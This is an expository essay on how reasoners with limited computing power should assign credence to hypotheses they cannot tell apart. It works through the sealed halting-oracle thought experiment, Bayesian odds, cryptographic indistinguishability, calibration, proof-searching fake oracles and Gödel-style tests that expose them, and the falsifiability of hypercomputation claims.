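# How computationally bounded evaluators should assign credence to hypotheses they cannot efficiently distinguish

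## What does it mean to be unable to tell two hypotheses apart?

A computationally bounded evaluator is an agent that assigns probabilities to hypotheses with limited computing time and memory, as every real reasoner does. Textbook probability theory mostly ignores these limits and assumes that anyone who holds a hypothesis immediately knows everything it predicts. Without that assumption, two hypotheses can make different predictions while the evaluator lacks the time or memory to run any test that separates them. What probability should it assign to each? Does it matter if one is uncomputable (no algorithm can produce its predictions, however long it runs) and the other is merely intractable (an algorithm can produce them, but only with more time than the evaluator has)? These questions belong to probability theory and decision theory, and most of the tools for studying them come from the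 theory of computation.

### The sealed box

Dai (2005), in the mailing-list post *is induction unformalizable?*, presented the problem as a story. Aliens tell Earth that some laws of physics are uncomputable, and offer to sell boxes that work as halting oracles, which correctly report whether any given computer program eventually stops. Each box answers one question an hour. Earth gets a free sample but may not open it. The sample passes every test scientists can think of, and people prepare to buy the boxes. Then an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its prior covers only computable worlds, so it gives halting oracles a probability of exactly zero and concludes that the sample has been right by chance. Dai meant this as an argument against such priors, since a human would eventually accept that the box is a halting oracle.

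Friedman (2004) had earlier told a similar story in *Crystal Ball Theory*, about a lead-shielded alien device in the Nevada desert that decides whether machines with at most 100 lines of rules halt, with a guarantee for the first 1,000 queries. The logician Martin Davis had already mentioned the possibility of visitors with an "oracle" in 1958, in a passage that *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) quotes.

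Two days after Dai's post, Hal Finney (2005) asked on the same list how well anyone could test such a box. Scientists could give it a problem they have already solved, but a right answer might only show that the box has much more computing power than humanity. They could instead give it a problem they cannot solve and check its answer. But if they can check the answer quickly, the problem belongs to the class NP, and the aliens may have discovered that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Finney found that much easier to imagine than a true oracle. Dai answered that testers could choose a random solution first and build a hard problem around it. Finney replied that problems built that way might be easier than typical ones.

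Luck is the weakest alternative to the aliens' claim. The serious alternative is that the device is a fake oracle, an ordinary computer that has far more time than its tester and is built to answer the tester's questions as a halting oracle would. In reply to Friedman's story, Chow (2004) imagined a second group of aliens who offer Earth a conventional computer 10^100 times more powerful than its own, and saw no real difference between trusting them and trusting the first group.

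### How evidence moves credence

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. In the Bayesian scheme, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present as the standard system for reasoning from data, an evaluator starts with a prior (its credences before the evidence) and uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior (its credences after). The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence that in fact turned up. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$, the rule is easiest to read in odds:

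$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. If both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of one in a million to a box being a genuine oracle, one in a thousand to it being a fake oracle, and nearly all the remaining probability to it guessing each answer by tossing a coin. The scientists ask the box questions whose answers they know, and it answers every one correctly.

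| Hypothesis | Before testing | After 10 right answers | After 40 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing box | 99.9% | 49.4% | about one in a billion |
| Fake oracle | 0.1% | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| Genuine oracle | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Each right answer halves the odds of the guessing box against either rival, so after forty its probability is negligible. The probability of the genuine oracle rises by a factor of about a thousand, all of it taken from the guessing box, and then levels off. The odds of fake against genuine are 1,000 to 1 in every column, and a million more right answers would not change them. The fraud-prevention AI is in an even worse position, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by.

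### Uncomputable and merely slow

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. For every program in an ordinary programming language, there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. If such a program H existed, a programmer could write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program, runs H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text, and does the opposite. D would loop for ever if H returned "stops", and would stop if H returned "runs for ever". H would therefore give the wrong answer when D is run on its own text, which contradicts the assumption that H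 is always correct, so H cannot exist.

The proof rules out only programs, which leaves open other conceivable devices. Turing himself introduced the idea of an oracle, and in the passage quoted in *Hypercomputation* (2012) he said only that it "cannot be a machine". The claim made by Dai's aliens is consistent with the proof because they appeal to uncomputable physics rather than a clever algorithm. As Finney noted in an earlier message, the proof assumes that only a finite amount of computation fits into a finite time, so a real oracle would need to contain an actual infinity.

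The proof also doesn't apply to a finite list of questions. For any such list, there is an ordinary program with the right answers written into it, even if nobody knows what those answers are. Davis (2004) made this point about Friedman's device, observing that the cap on the size of the machines entirely removes the conceptual problem of uncomputability. An evaluator only ever sees finitely many answers, so some computable hypothesis always fits the record of the box's behaviour.

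Whether a computable problem can be solved in practice depends on how the running time grows with the size $n$ of the input. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the usual convention, which calls an algorithm efficient if a polynomial such as $n^2$ bounds its running time, and inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like $2^n$. At $n = 1000$, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs a million, or about a millisecond on a machine that does a billion steps a second. One that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{301}$, and according to Aaronson the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer finishes. The convention has some odd results, such as counting $n^{10000}$ as efficient, but it matches practice often enough that the field has settled on it.

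Four classes of yes-or-no problem come up repeatedly in what follows:

- P: problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP: problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: problems where every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

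Each class contains the one before it, and the halting problem lies outside them all. Nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P and NP differ, according to Aaronson, but nobody has proved it. It was still unproved when the Polish RMF24 news report *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* described newly announced proofs on related questions. Finney's worry can't be ruled out, though few experts think it likely to be right.

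Leitsch and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for boxes. A "strong" hypercomputer computes something no Turing machine can, while a "weak" one computes something a Turing machine also can, but much faster than any Turing machine could. Chow (2004), in another message to Friedman's list, thought the distinction between computable and uncomputable functions was the wrong one to worry about.

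### Indistinguishable to whom?

Cryptographers have a precise notion of two things that no affordable test separates. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two random sources, and let a test $T$ be any procedure that looks at a sample and outputs 1 ("yes") or 0 ("no"). The advantage of the test is the gap between its two acceptance probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_T(X,Y) = \bigl|\Pr[T(X)=1] - \Pr[T(Y)=1]\bigr|$$

A test that ignores its input has advantage 0, and one that never errs has advantage 1. The sources $X$ and $Y$ are computationally indistinguishable for a class of tests $\mathcal{T}$ if $\mathrm{Adv}_T(X,Y) \le \varepsilon$ for every $T$ in $\mathcal{T}$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. In the usual theoretical definition, $\mathcal{T}$ contains all tests that run in polynomial time, and $\varepsilon$ must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every positive polynomial $p$.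 When a source is a box, the test may query it before giving a verdict.

The definition depends on which tests are allowed. The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. A generator that turns 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings. A tester with unlimited time could list all of these outputs and accept only strings on the list. It would accept the generator's string every time and a truly random string with probability at most $2^{-100}$, so its advantage would be practically 1. If the generator is good, no efficient test does appreciably better than guessing. No one has proved that good generators exist, and Aaronson notes that their existence would imply that P differs from NP.

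By contrast, two hypotheses can match in every observation, as with two permanently sealed boxes that run the same program on chips of different colours. Here every test has an advantage of 0, even with no time limit. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call the largest advantage any test can reach the total variation distance. It is 0 for the two boxes and almost 1 for the generator against true randomness, although the tester has too little computing power to detect that difference. Chow (2004) argued that if no experiment could separate two physical theories even in principle, the choice between them must rest on something less compelling than refutation. An evaluator facing the generator is in a different situation, because a fact that would settle the question exists and someone with more time could find it.

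The sealed box is closer to the generator than to the chips, because a genuine oracle and a fake one differ observably. Turing proved that any particular ordinary computer fails to predict correctly whether some program will stop, so a fake oracle's output for that program would differ from a genuine one's. But the tester has to recognise the error. Running the program for long enough will expose a false "runs for ever", but no finite wait can expose a false "stops". In general, then, a reasoner needs a source of correct answers about halting, and not just a faster computer, to tell the two apart.

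The particular difficulty with a halting box is that the tester often cannot tell whether an answer the box has already given is right. This differs from the ordinary problem of induction, which is that finitely many right answers never guarantee the next one. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* reduces the whole task of verifying an alien oracle to the problem of induction. But that problem applies to every black box, and Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, pointed out that the same reasoning would stop anyone from knowing that a pocket calculator really multiplies.

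### Calibration

Testers also judge evaluators, usually by their calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities agree with frequencies. Suppose an evaluator looks at ten programs and gives each a 70 per cent chance of stopping. If seven stop, its forecasts match the frequency. But ten programs are too few to judge calibration, because even if 70 per cent were exactly right for each program, exactly seven would stop only about 27 per cent of the time. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) therefore requires a large and varied set of forecasts. A forecaster $p$ is perfectly calibrated if $\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v] = v$ for every value $v$ that it uses, where $y = 1$ if the event happens and $y = 0$ otherwise.

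Calibration is a weak requirement. If rain falls every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50 per cent is calibrated, and so is one who announces 100 per cent on rainy days and 0 per cent on dry days. *Calibeating* (2022) uses this example to show that calibrated forecasts can differ greatly in usefulness, and *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats an overall match between forecasts and outcomes as only a "sanity check".

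Calibration is itself a kind of indistinguishability. Gopalan and Hu compare pairs of forecasts and real outcomes with pairs of the same forecasts and simulated outcomes, where each simulated outcome comes from a coin whose bias equals the forecast. Perfect calibration means that the two collections of pairs have the same distribution. A weaker requirement is that they be indistinguishable to a restricted set of tests.

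### Three ways to treat two hypotheses alike

When an evaluator cannot tell a genuine oracle from a fake one, saying that it must "treat them alike" can mean three different things.

Two hypotheses have *equal prior credence* when the evaluator assigns them the same probability before any test. Later tests may still tell them apart. For example, if a fair coin decides which of two boxes goes on the table, each box has the same prior probability of being there, even if one glance would show which it is.

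*Fixed odds* means that no test the evaluator can feasibly run shifts the ratio between the two credences, whatever that ratio was. In the table above, the odds are fixed at 1,000 to 1. If an evaluator has credence $\pi$ in one hypothesis and $1-\pi$ in the other, a yes-or-no test with advantage $a$ moves its credence up or down by an average of $2\pi(1-\pi)a$, which is never more than $a/2$. A single rare result can still move it by more than the average. An outcome with probability $10^{-9}$ under one hypothesis and $10^{-12}$ under the other multiplies the odds by a thousand, although a test for that outcome has an advantage of less than one in a billion.

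*Equal predictions* means that the evaluator would give every future event the same probability under either hypothesis. This is what a buyer mostly cares about, and Finney remarked that even a fake that solves every problem put to it is probably worth the money. But fixed odds do not guarantee equal predictions. Davis believed he could write a machine small enough for Friedman's device that halts only if the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. Suppose the box prints "does not halt" for this machine. If the box is a genuine oracle, nobody will ever find a counterexample to the conjecture, but if it is a fake, somebody might. The two hypotheses therefore give different predictions about a discovery that could come in a century, even though they agree on everything the evaluator can check this year.

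Conversely, evaluators with very different credences can make nearly the same forecasts. A comment on the post *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* makes this point about Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives each program of length n bits a weight of 2^−n. When the prior is used to predict future observations, its total logarithmic score is at most a constant worse than any computable forecaster's, even when the source of the observations is uncomputable.

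The first reply to Dai's story confuses two of these meanings. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote that for a finite mind the probability that something is uncomputable should equal the probability that it is uncomputable within that mind's resources, because no evidence the mind can grasp distinguishes the two. But without such evidence, Bayes' rule only preserves the odds the evaluator began with, which need not be equal. Taken literally, the equation also gives zero credence to the fake oracle, the explanation that Finney thought easier to believe. Anything uncomputable is also uncomputable within the mind's resources, so the second probability is the first plus the probability that the thing is computable but beyond those resources, as a fake oracle would be. If the two are equal, the added probability must be zero.

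## Can an ordinary computer pass for a halting oracle?

An ordinary program can contain any finite list of right answers, so a fake oracle always exists in principle. It is less clear whether anyone could build one without knowing the answers beforehand, or whether a clever tester would catch it anyway. Commenters in the LessWrong forum thread *From the "weird math questions" department* worked on both problems, some by designing fakes and others by designing tests.

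### A fake that fails only on long programs

The thread starts with a crude fake oracle that answers correctly about every program up to some length $N$ and prints "does not halt" for every longer one. The tester does not know $N$ and has only finite time.

No test procedure can reliably tell this fake from a genuine oracle, as the commenter cousin_it argued. Suppose some procedure could. Run on a genuine oracle, it would ask finitely many questions, receive correct answers, and output "genuine". Let $N$ be the length of the longest question it asked. A fake with that limit gives the same answers, so the procedure outputs "genuine" for the fake too. A tester with time for $t$ steps cannot write down a question longer than $t$ bits, so a single fake with $N = t$ fools every tester limited to $t$ steps.

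Other commenters objected that the fake is easy to catch. The tester can ask about longer and longer programs that obviously stop, such as programs that print a single 1, then two, and so on. Once the programs are longer than $N$, the box prints a false "does not halt". If the tester doubles the length each time, exposing the fake takes only about $\log_2 N$ questions. Given enough time, this method catches every fake of this kind, but it can never confirm that an oracle is genuine, because the tester would have to keep asking forever. One commenter noted that although each broken oracle can be caught by some detector, no single detector catches them all.

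A subtler fake also defeats the growing list of easy programs. It runs any program it receives for BB(N) steps, where BB(N), the "busy beaver" number, is the largest number of steps that any halting program of up to $N$ bits takes. This box is right about every program of up to $N$ bits, and about longer programs that stop within BB(N) steps. To expose it, the tester needs a program that runs for more than BB(N) steps but that the tester knows will stop.

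Both designs require the builder to know something that no algorithm supplies in general, so their existence on paper doesn't show that anyone could build one. A table of answers for all programs of up to 20 bits has about two million entries and takes up only 262 kilobytes, and a later section explains how a far shorter program can hold the same information. But somebody has to work out the answers, and a table that covered long enough programs would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

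### A fake that searches for proofs

Another commenter proposed a fake that needs more time than its tester but no special knowledge. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. PA can express that a given program halts, and a computer can check mechanically whether a string of symbols is a valid PA proof. When the box receives a program $P$, it searches every string of up to $N$ symbols for a PA proof that $P$ halts or that $P$ does not halt. If it finds one, it prints the matching answer; otherwise it prints a default, which was "halts" in the commenter's first version.

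The commenter claimed that if $N$ equals the number of steps the tester can afford, the tester can never catch the box out. There are three cases:

- The box finds a proof that $P$ halts. The answer is right, as long as PA proves only true statements about halting.
- The box finds a proof that $P$ does not halt. The answer is right if PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. If $P$ did halt, a complete record of its run would amount to a PA proof that it halts, and PA would contradict itself.
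- The box finds neither and prints "halts". This may be wrong, but then $P$ runs for ever, and running it will never prove the box wrong. The tester can't produce a PA proof of length $N$ or less that $P$ runs for ever either, because the box would have found it.

If PA is consistent, this box is right about every program that halts, however small $N$ is, but so is a box that always prints "halts". The search matters for programs that obviously never halt, such as one that prints 1 forever. PA has a short proof that this program never halts, and any tester would notice if the box got it wrong.

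The commenter described the extra time as "only exponentially more" than the tester has, which is a great deal. Measuring proofs in bits, there are about $2^{N+1}$ strings of length up to $N$. A machine that checks a billion strings a second would check them all in about 2 milliseconds for $N = 20$, 26 days for $N = 50$, and 80 trillion years for $N = 100$. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, too few for any interesting proof. Chow's second group of aliens offered a conventional computer 10^100 times more powerful than Earth's. If Earth's checks a billion strings a second, the aliens' computer could check all strings up to only about 360 bits in a second. That is 45 characters, which is shorter than proofs mathematicians can write by hand.

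These figures assume that the box searches by brute force. It could first run $P$ for a while, which would detect a short run much faster than searching for a proof of it. More importantly, whether $P$ has a PA proof of at most $N$ bits is an NP question, because anyone given the proof can check it quickly. If the aliens have a fast method for NP problems, as Finney suspected, the box needs only polynomially more time than its tester, which makes the fake far easier to build.

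### Programs that expose the box

A second commenter, taking the tester's side, replied with a program $C$ that lists all PA proofs one after another and halts if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, $C$ runs for ever. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so no PA proof of any length shows that $C$ runs for ever. The box therefore prints "halts", and a tester who trusts PA concludes that the box is a fake. The question takes almost no effort to ask, and it works however large $N$ is.

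The builder then asked whether the tester could do the same if the default were "does not halt". This box gets $C$ right. It can be wrong only about programs that halt but have no PA proof of halting of length $N$ or less. If a program halts quickly, the record of its run is a short proof that it halts. The commenter put the length of this proof at a constant multiple of the running time. Copying the whole memory at every step would make the proof longer than that, but the builder can allow for this with a larger $N$. So the box is right about every program that the tester can run to the end.

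With this default, the box differs from a genuine oracle only in its limit $N$. In the post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know*, cousin_it pointed out that every program that halts has a "long and boring" PA proof that it does. A device that could tell whether PA proves that a program halts, however long the proof, would therefore be a halting oracle. The tester needs a program that halts but whose shortest PA proof of halting is longer than $N$.

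The commenter offered two programs. The first, which we can call $B$, checks all PA proofs of length up to $N^c$ for some constant $c$. It loops forever if it finds a contradiction and halts otherwise. If PA is consistent, $B$ halts, but a PA proof of this must show that PA has no contradiction of length up to $N^c$. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (Urquhart, 2018) cites the logician Pavel Pudlák's lower bound of $n/(\log n)^2$ on the length of a proof that no contradiction of length $n$ or less exists. With $n = N^2$ the bound is $N^2/(2\log N)^2$, which exceeds $N$ once $N$ is large, so $c = 2$ is enough to make the proof too long for the box to find. PA does prove these statements, and according to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017), Pudlák also showed that the length of the shortest proofs is at most polynomial in $n$, so a box with a somewhat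 larger search limit would get $B$ right.

The second program needs no theorem about the length of proofs. Program $A$ goes through all PA proofs of length up to $N$. If it finds a proof that $A$ halts, it loops for ever. Otherwise it halts. (A program can refer to its own text by a standard construction, so the definition is not circular.) The argument that $A$ defeats the box goes as follows:

1. There are finitely many strings of length up to $N$, so the search ends. $A$ then either halts or enters its loop.
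2. Suppose the search finds a PA proof that $A$ halts. Then $A$ enters its loop and never halts.
3. The search up to that point is a finite computation, and PA can verify any finite computation step by step. So PA also proves that $A$ enters its loop and never halts.
4. PA now proves both that $A$ halts and that it does not, so PA is inconsistent.
5. If PA is consistent, then, the search finds nothing and $A$ halts. And no PA proof of length $N$ or less says that $A$ halts, since the search would have found it.

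The box finds no proof that $A$ halts, because step 5 rules out the proofs it searches for. It also finds no proof that $A$ runs for ever, because $A$ does halt and a consistent PA cannot prove otherwise. So it prints its default, "does not halt", which is wrong. The builder conceded at this point.

| Program | Behaviour if PA is consistent | Box with default "halts" | Box with default "does not halt" |
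|---|---|---|---|
| Prints 1 for ever | Runs for ever | Right | Right |
| $C$: searches all proofs for a contradiction | Runs for ever | Wrong | Right |
| $B$: searches up to length $N^c$ for a contradiction | Halts | Right | Wrong |
| $A$: searches up to length $N$ for a proof that it halts | Halts | Right | Wrong |

A tester who doesn't know which default the builder chose can ask about both $C$ and $A$, and one of the answers will be wrong.

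### What the tester has to trust

Program $A$ is short enough to write on a page, but it takes about $2^N$ steps to run. At $N = 100$ and a billion steps a second, the tester would again have to wait trillions of years to see it stop. The tester can argue that the box is wrong but can't demonstrate it by running $A$.

This still gives the tester useful evidence. If PA is consistent, a test that asks one question, about $A$, and accepts the box if it prints "halts" has an advantage of 1 between a genuine oracle and the box with the default "does not halt". The two are therefore computationally distinguishable, even though no program that the tester can run to the end separates them. The definition of advantage requires an efficient test that gives different results on the two boxes, but the tester doesn't have to confirm afterwards which answer was correct.

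Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of one in a million to PA being inconsistent, and thinks this particular fake 1,000 times more probable than a genuine oracle. The box prints "does not halt" for $A$. The fake was practically certain to print this, but a genuine oracle would do so only if PA is inconsistent. The odds in favour of the fake therefore rise from a thousand to one to at least a billion to one. They don't become infinite, because the box might be genuine and PA inconsistent. A tester could ask the box where the contradiction in PA is, and this kind of questioning leads to interactive proofs, the subject of the next section.

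Few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, but Edward Nelson did, and the mailing-list discussion that Urquhart contributed to was about how to convince him. In that discussion, Chow considered the weaker statement that PA has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than 2^1000. Similarly, the contradiction in step 4 of the argument about program $A$ would have a definite maximum length, so the tester only has to trust that PA contains no contradiction up to that length.

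The tester doesn't need to know $N$ exactly, because an overestimate works just as well. If $A$ searches up to a larger limit $M$, then there is no PA proof of length $M$ or less that $A$ halts, and so there is none of length $N$ or less. The tester can use $M = 2^{2^{1000}}$, which takes only a few symbols to write and exceeds the search limit of any machine that could fit into the observable universe.

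The tester does need to know, or guess, that the box searches for proofs in PA.

### Stronger proof systems

The builder can give the box a stronger theory, such as PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". With that axiom, the five-step argument becomes a proof within the theory that $A$ halts. The proof would fill perhaps a few pages, and its length hardly depends on $M$, because the argument is the same for every limit. A blind search would never reach a proof that long, but the builder could write the argument into the box as one of the first things to try. The box then answers correctly about $A$, $B$ and $C$.

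The tester can write a new version of $A$ that searches for proofs in the stronger theory. To be confident that this version halts, the tester has to believe the stronger theory is consistent. Anyone who thinks the axioms of PA are true should believe this, since the extra axiom is then true as well. But the builder can add another axiom, that the stronger theory is consistent, or move to a much stronger system such as set theory. The tester has to write a new version of $A$ for each new theory, and at some point may no longer be sure that the theory is consistent.

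A tester that starts with a strong theory doesn't have to try weaker ones too. A version of $A$ that searches for proofs in set theory also defeats a box that uses PA, because set theory can reproduce every PA proof, and the tester can set $M$ high enough to allow for any difference in proof length. The tester therefore does best to use the strongest theory it trusts, which lets it catch any box of this design whose theory is no stronger.

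A tester who trusts a slightly stronger theory than the box uses may be able to expose the box even if its search limit is increased polynomially. Freund and Pakhomov report a conjecture of Pudlák's about PA's proofs that PA plus "PA is consistent" contains no contradiction of length up to $n$. He conjectures that no polynomial in $n$ bounds the length of the shortest such proofs. A tester who trusts the stronger theory can ask about a program that looks for such a contradiction and halts if there is none. If he is right, a box restricted to PA would fail for some values of $n$ even if its search limit were $n^2$, $n^{10}$ or any other fixed power of $n$.

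A similar exchange took place in the comments under Dai's post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. One commenter claimed that some devices cannot be distinguished from halting oracles even with all the computing resources in the universe, and gave the example of a box that reports whether a program "can be proven to halt using a proof shorter than 3^^^3 bits". The number 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. The commenter added that the universal prior gives this box, like everything computable, a probability above zero.

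The reply was a variant of program $A$. It lists every machine that some formal system $S$ proves to halt with a proof shorter than 3^^^3 bits, then loops if it finds itself on the list and halts if it doesn't. The tester only has to write this program down and ask the box whether it halts, so it doesn't matter that, as somebody objected, nobody could carry out the analysis within the lifetime of the universe. The huge limit doesn't help the box pass, since the tester can write "3^^^3" as easily as the builder can.

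A better objection was that the tester has to guess $S$ or a more powerful system. The commenter who raised it considered a family of systems in which some members can prove that the trick programs aimed at others halt. But a tester who worked out how the family was constructed could write a program that goes through all its members. The commenter then asked how a tester who had tried many logics, and seen the box pass every time, could be sure they hadn't missed one. The box might also combine a proof system with a routine for recognising trick questions.

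The tester has to guess because the box is sealed. Every fake is an ordinary program, and a tester who had its text could use it to write the program $D$ from the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, which the fake would get wrong. Someone in the weird-math thread suggested getting around this with a program that consults the box while it runs. Others replied that an ordinary program can't call a sealed box as a subroutine, because the box is not a program. And if the box had to answer questions about programs that consult it, even a genuine oracle would fail, because one of those programs could ask about itself and do the opposite of what the box answers.

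None of these programs exposes the crude fake from the start of the thread if the fake's limit is high enough. With a limit of a million bits, the fake answers correctly about $A$ for every proof system and every $M$ that a tester can describe within that limit.

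## Which claims about a black box can a tester with limited time check?

The tester in the last section could expose a proof-searching box only after guessing which axioms it used. A better test would work whatever is inside the box. Some claims allow such a test if the tester can wait as long as necessary, and a few allow one within a reasonable time.

### Which wrong answers can a tester expose?

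The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable. For a claim about a box, we can take this to mean that if the claim is false, some finite number of questions and finite computation will show this.

Jessica Taylor argued that "this box is a halting oracle" fails Popper's standard, because a tester has no general method for exposing a false "halts". A slightly different device, which she called a constructive halting oracle, passes. For each program, it prints either "never halts" or a number of steps within which the program halts. If it prints 5,000 and the program is still running after 5,000 steps, the tester knows the answer is wrong. A constructive halting oracle can do everything an ordinary halting oracle can, so no program can compute its answers. Taylor concluded that hypercomputation is a meaningful hypothesis by that standard, and that nobody should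 rule it out in advance as nonsense.

Requiring a number of steps would have helped the tester check the box that printed "halts" by default. For program $C$, which searches for a contradiction in PA, the box would have had to print a number, and the tester could have run $C$ for that many steps. But if the number were enormous, running $C$ for that long would still have been impractical.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, objected that nobody can observe an arbitrary whole number all at once. A real tester reads finitely many symbols an hour, so the box has to print its number digit by digit, and the tester doesn't know how long the number will be. If the box never stopped printing, the digits so far would always be the start of some longer number, so the tester could never declare the answer wrong.

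Such a box could even be perfectly coherent. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models, $C$ halts after a non-standard number of steps. A box that described such a model would report that $C$ halts. If the tester asked whether the number of steps was greater than a million, or than 3^^^3, the box would answer yes every time, and nothing it printed would contradict PA. To refute the claim that $C$ halts, the tester would need an axiom that goes beyond PA, such as the statement that PA is consistent.

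Taylor's second version avoids the problem by using one-bit answers. It considers programs that output either 0 or 1 if they halt. An arbitration oracle prints the correct output of every program that halts, and may print either digit for a program that runs for ever. If a black box prints a wrong digit, the program must halt, so the tester can run it and see the right one.

No ordinary program can be an arbitration oracle, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. If a program $O$ were one, a program $N$ could run $O$ on $N$'s own text and output the opposite bit, making $O$'s answer about $N$ wrong. So the claim "this box is an arbitration oracle" is falsifiable even by a tester who sees only one bit at a time, although it describes something no algorithm can do.

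Kosoy's deceptive box is also an arbitration oracle. PA can verify any finished run of a program, so every model of PA, standard or not, contains the right output for every program that halts. An ordinary computer therefore couldn't completely describe a non-standard model. The box is an uncomputable device that imitates a more powerful one.

Taylor also argued that a tester who reasons with PA can't go any higher than this. With an arbitration oracle, one can go through the statements of arithmetic one at a time and declare each true or false without ever contradicting PA or an earlier declaration. For each statement, one asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a disproof. These declarations are enough to imitate a halting oracle, or any stronger oracle that the language of arithmetic can define and whose existence is consistent with PA. The tester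 could never prove in PA that the imitation is wrong.

### Credences that approach the truth

According to a theorem that Kosoy stated, an evaluator testing for a plain halting oracle can't get even a guarantee weaker than proof, that its credence will approach the truth in the long run. For any particular uncomputable function $h$ with yes-or-no answers, no computable series of tests produces a credence that tends to 1 if the box computes $h$ and to 0 if it doesn't. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, had already proved essentially the same result for any theory that predicts every observation and allows only finitely many possible observations at each stage.

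To see why, we can number the questions 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that a box amounts to an infinite sequence of bits. We then suppose that a procedure with the desired behaviour exists.

1. When the box computes $h$, the credence tends to 1. So there is a stage $N$ after which it always stays above 1/2.
2. Let $K$ be the set of all bit sequences for which the credence stays above 1/2 at every stage after $N$. The sequence for $h$ is in $K$. Nothing else is, because for every other sequence the credence tends to 0.
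3. If a sequence is not in $K$, finitely many of its bits are enough to show this. At some stage after $N$ its credence is 1/2 or lower, and by then the procedure has read only finitely many bits.
4. This gives a way to compute $h$'s answer to question $k$. List all bit strings of some length, run the procedure on each, and cross out every string whose credence falls to 1/2 or lower after stage $N$. Repeat with longer and longer strings until all those left have the same bit in position $k$. Print that bit.
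5. If this never ended, there would be strings of every length that survive and have the wrong bit in position $k$. They form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point. By König's lemma, such a tree contains an infinite path. The path would be a sequence in $K$ with the wrong bit in position $k$, but $K$ contains only $h$.

So $h$ is computable, which contradicts the assumption. The program in step 4 needs the number $N$. Even if nobody knows $N$, some program has the right value written into it, which is enough to make $h$ computable. Letting the procedure toss coins doesn't help, because averaging its credence over all possible tosses gives a deterministic procedure with the same limits.

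If $h$ is computable, such tests are easy to find. To test whether a pocket calculator multiplies, an evaluator can compare its answers with the right ones, drop its credence to 0 at the first mistake, and otherwise set it to $1 - 1/n$ after $n$ questions. This partly answers a question from Chow, who wanted a precise account of the extrapolations physics allows that would rule out ever believing in a hypercomputer without also ruling out belief in calculators. The theorem separates the two cases only in the limit, because after any finite number of questions the evaluator has seen finitely many right answers in both.

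The theorem doesn't cover Taylor's oracles, for different reasons. A constructive halting oracle has infinitely many possible answers to a single question. If a program never halts, the tester can eventually refute each answer of the form "halts within n steps", but will at no time have refuted them all. The tree in step 5 then has infinitely many branches at one point, so König's lemma doesn't apply. If the box instead sends its number one digit at a time, each point has finitely many branches and the lemma applies again. But there is now an additional infinite path, the number whose digits never end, which corresponds to Kosoy's deceptive box.

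Kelly and Schulte construct a theory that shows how much difference unlimited answers can make. The theory makes one definite prediction for every observation, and a computer can refute it if it is false, even though its predictions cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic. They attach to each prediction a number that helps the computer check it, much as Taylor's box attaches a number of steps.

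Step 2 fails for arbitration oracles. An arbitration oracle may print anything about programs that run for ever, so $K$ contains many different functions. An evaluator can become more and more confident that a box is one of them without finding out which. Kosoy added that gaining this confidence would take an extremely long time, and that fairly simple rival explanations would remain plausible for longer than any computable function of their length could bound.

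### Short refutations

A finite computation can still be far too long to run. If an arbitration oracle is wrong about a program that takes $2^{1000}$ steps, no tester will ever find out by running it. The economic theorists Ronen Gradwohl and Eran Shmaya proposed a stricter standard called tractable falsifiability. Whenever the observations contradict a theory, there must be a short proof of the contradiction, meaning one of polynomial length that a tester can check in polynomial time. They gave examples of economic theories that are falsifiable in Popper's sense but not in this one.

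Their standard requires that a short proof exists, but not that anyone can find it. Suppose a box reports whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If it wrongly prints "impossible", a valid colouring is a short proof of the mistake, but finding one may take exponential time. If it wrongly prints "possible", no short proof of the mistake is known to exist in general. Asking the box to supply the colouring solves this second problem, just as asking for a number of steps did for halting.

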